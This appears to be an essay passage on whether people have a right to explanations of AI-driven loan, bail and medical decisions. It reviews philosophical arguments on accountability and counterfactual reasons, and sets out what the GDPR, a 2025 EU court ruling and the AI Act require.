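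This reply seems right about the hospital case, provided that the doctor has real control. If the patient dies, the family can ask whether the hospital tested the system on similar patients, whether the chart was correct, and why the doctor deferred to the system. The doctor can answer these questions without knowing how the system combined the measurements. The hospital can be held responsible for choosing the system, and the developer for any defect in it.

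An applicant who is refused a loan needs to reach someone with the time, information and authority to reverse the decision. The bank employee who delivers the refusal is often the wrong person to ask, because an employee who can only read it out can't correct a mistake.

Lazar adds that accountability requires a record of which people made which choices. He gives the example of COMPAS, software that American courts use to score the risk of re-arrest. The head of the company behind it could tell engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness, and so influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Even with a perfect account of the software's calculations, the public would not know who had made that choice or with what authority.

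Véliz and colleagues wonder whether transparency would also make doctors less complacent, because others could hold them more accountable for following bad advice. That is possible, but the apartment-price experiments give reason for doubt because people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its large mistake.

### The case against a right to explanation

People often can't give the real reasons for their decisions either. A loan officer may sincerely give an applicant's debts as the reason for refusing a loan when the applicant's accent influenced the decision. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject holding medical AI to a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers.

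Lazar answers that institutions can explain their decisions without knowing what anyone was thinking. They can show what procedure the loan officer followed, what evidence was on file, and whether similar applicants were treated similarly. This is a good answer, but it also requires less of AI systems, since a bank can show much the same things about a model that nobody fully understands. However, the loan officer was supposed to apply a written lending policy, which others can read and compare with the decision, while a trained model's policy may not be written down anywhere.

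Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of the decisions that affect them. They think an explanation is usually superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people need. They accept that an explanation will sometimes be the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in other areas of policy.

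An explained decision can also wrong people by being less accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people who would repay a loan apply for one. An opaque model wrongly refuses 50 of them, and a simpler model that can give its reasons wrongly refuses 80. Thirty more people go without a loan they should have had, though they do know why. The reasons might let some of them appeal. If c is the share of wrong refusals that appeals correct, and the opaque model allows no useful appeals, the simpler model does less harm when

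80 × (1 − c) < 50, or c > 37.5%

A bank that entered the wrong income for many applicants might reach that share. But if most wrong refusals are based on accurate data about people who are better risks than they look, few appeals will succeed, because nothing in the explanation is false.

Vredenburgh and Lazar can both argue that reasons matter for more than accuracy. This is convincing when a government holds the power, but much less so when insisting on reasons would lead to a patient's death. Vredenburgh's test for whether a right exists also takes into account the burdens it would impose, so she can't ignore the 30 extra refusals.

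In *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023), Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that opaque systems sometimes violate a duty to give people proper consideration. If they are right, a bank could violate this duty to an applicant even when it can explain its decision, for example by never asking whether its model suits people with irregular incomes.

### Reasons without the mechanism

None of these arguments requires the applicant or the patient to know how the model works. The bank can find useful reasons by running its model again with different inputs. Suppose it lends when the model estimates a chance of default below 5%, and it refuses an applicant with an estimate of 7%. When it reruns the model with the applicant's debts lowered from €12,000 to €8,000, the estimate drops to 4.8%. The bank can then tell the applicant that the debts mattered, and roughly how much, even though neither knows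 how the model produced the two estimates.

Such an answer has limits when factors interact. Paying off €4,000 might help only if the applicant also keeps the same job, so the bank should test other likely changes before giving advice. The answer also describes what would change the model's output, which may not be what makes people more likely to repay. Vredenburgh therefore wants people to learn what generally causes the outcome that the rules reward. Kolářová and Schmude (2025) add, in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, that people need a justification as well as a description. For example, an applicant who learns that their postcode counted against them will also want to know why it should count.

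To keep costs down, Vredenburgh would let institutions use a complex model and explain its decisions with simpler, approximate rules. Experts would help people use these explanations at no charge, as caseworkers do in some welfare systems. But an explanation of this kind could be easy to understand and still misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

Vredenburgh would ban opaque procedures for high-stakes decisions that impose harms or withhold something people are entitled to, if the opacity keeps people from learning how to comply with the rules. For decisions that distribute benefits, such as jobs, she allows more abstract explanations. Her argument doesn't rule out a system merely because its operators can't follow every step.

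### Patients, borrowers and citizens

A patient who can refuse a treatment needs less explanation than a citizen who can't refuse a tax bill. The doctor can tell the patient that an AI system recommended the treatment, that the doctor would have chosen a different one, and how often systems and doctors have been right. They can then discuss what each treatment would involve. If the patient chooses the recommended one, nobody has imposed it. Durán and Jongsma similarly think doctors should be able to explain what the suggested treatments would mean for the patient, rather than how the algorithm works.

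Lazar argues that consent justifies little unless people have a reasonable alternative. An unconscious patient can't consent, and a patient whose only nearby hospital always follows the system has little choice. A defendant can't opt out of a bail decision, and a family on benefits can't avoid the benefits office.

Borrowers are somewhere in between, because they can try another bank. If each of three banks refuses 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, 1 good applicant in 1,000 will be refused by all three. If all three buy the same score from the same company and apply it the same way, 1 in 10 will be. Vredenburgh therefore thinks that detailed personal explanations matter less in a society where banks use several different scoring models.

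### European law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

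The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online loan as an example of an automated decision. The hospital case usually falls outside the rules on such decisions because a doctor makes the final decision. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By similar reasoning, the hospital system's recommendations might count as automated decisions under Article 22 if a doctor followed them every time. The hospital would then generally need the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, because these decisions use health data.

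In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what Article 15 requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not, because she could not be expected to understand either.

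The Court added that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining its decisions. If the company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on that output too much, and override or stop the system. Article 86 gives people who are significantly affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers credit scoring and emergency triage, but not ordinary treatment recommendations.

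Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amendment called the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the date for systems that assess credit moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

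It is less clear whether the delay applies to Article 86. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 may still stand. But it applies only to high-risk systems, which Chapter III defines, so people may not be able to use it in practice before December 2027.

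None of these rules requires anyone to understand a system's reasoning before relying on its decisions. The GDPR requires some general information in advance, but people get an explanation of a particular decision afterwards, when they ask for it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest, because overseers have to understand the system's limits while they use it. A doctor could meet that requirement by knowing which patients the system handles badly and being free to overrule it, without knowing why it recommended a particular drug.

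The Court's ruling may still force companies to do some of this work early. A bank that can't find out which principles its model applies can't give a refused applicant the explanation it owes, and it can't use the model's complexity as an excuse. To use the model lawfully for automatic refusals, the bank needs to have a way to explain them before any applicant asks.
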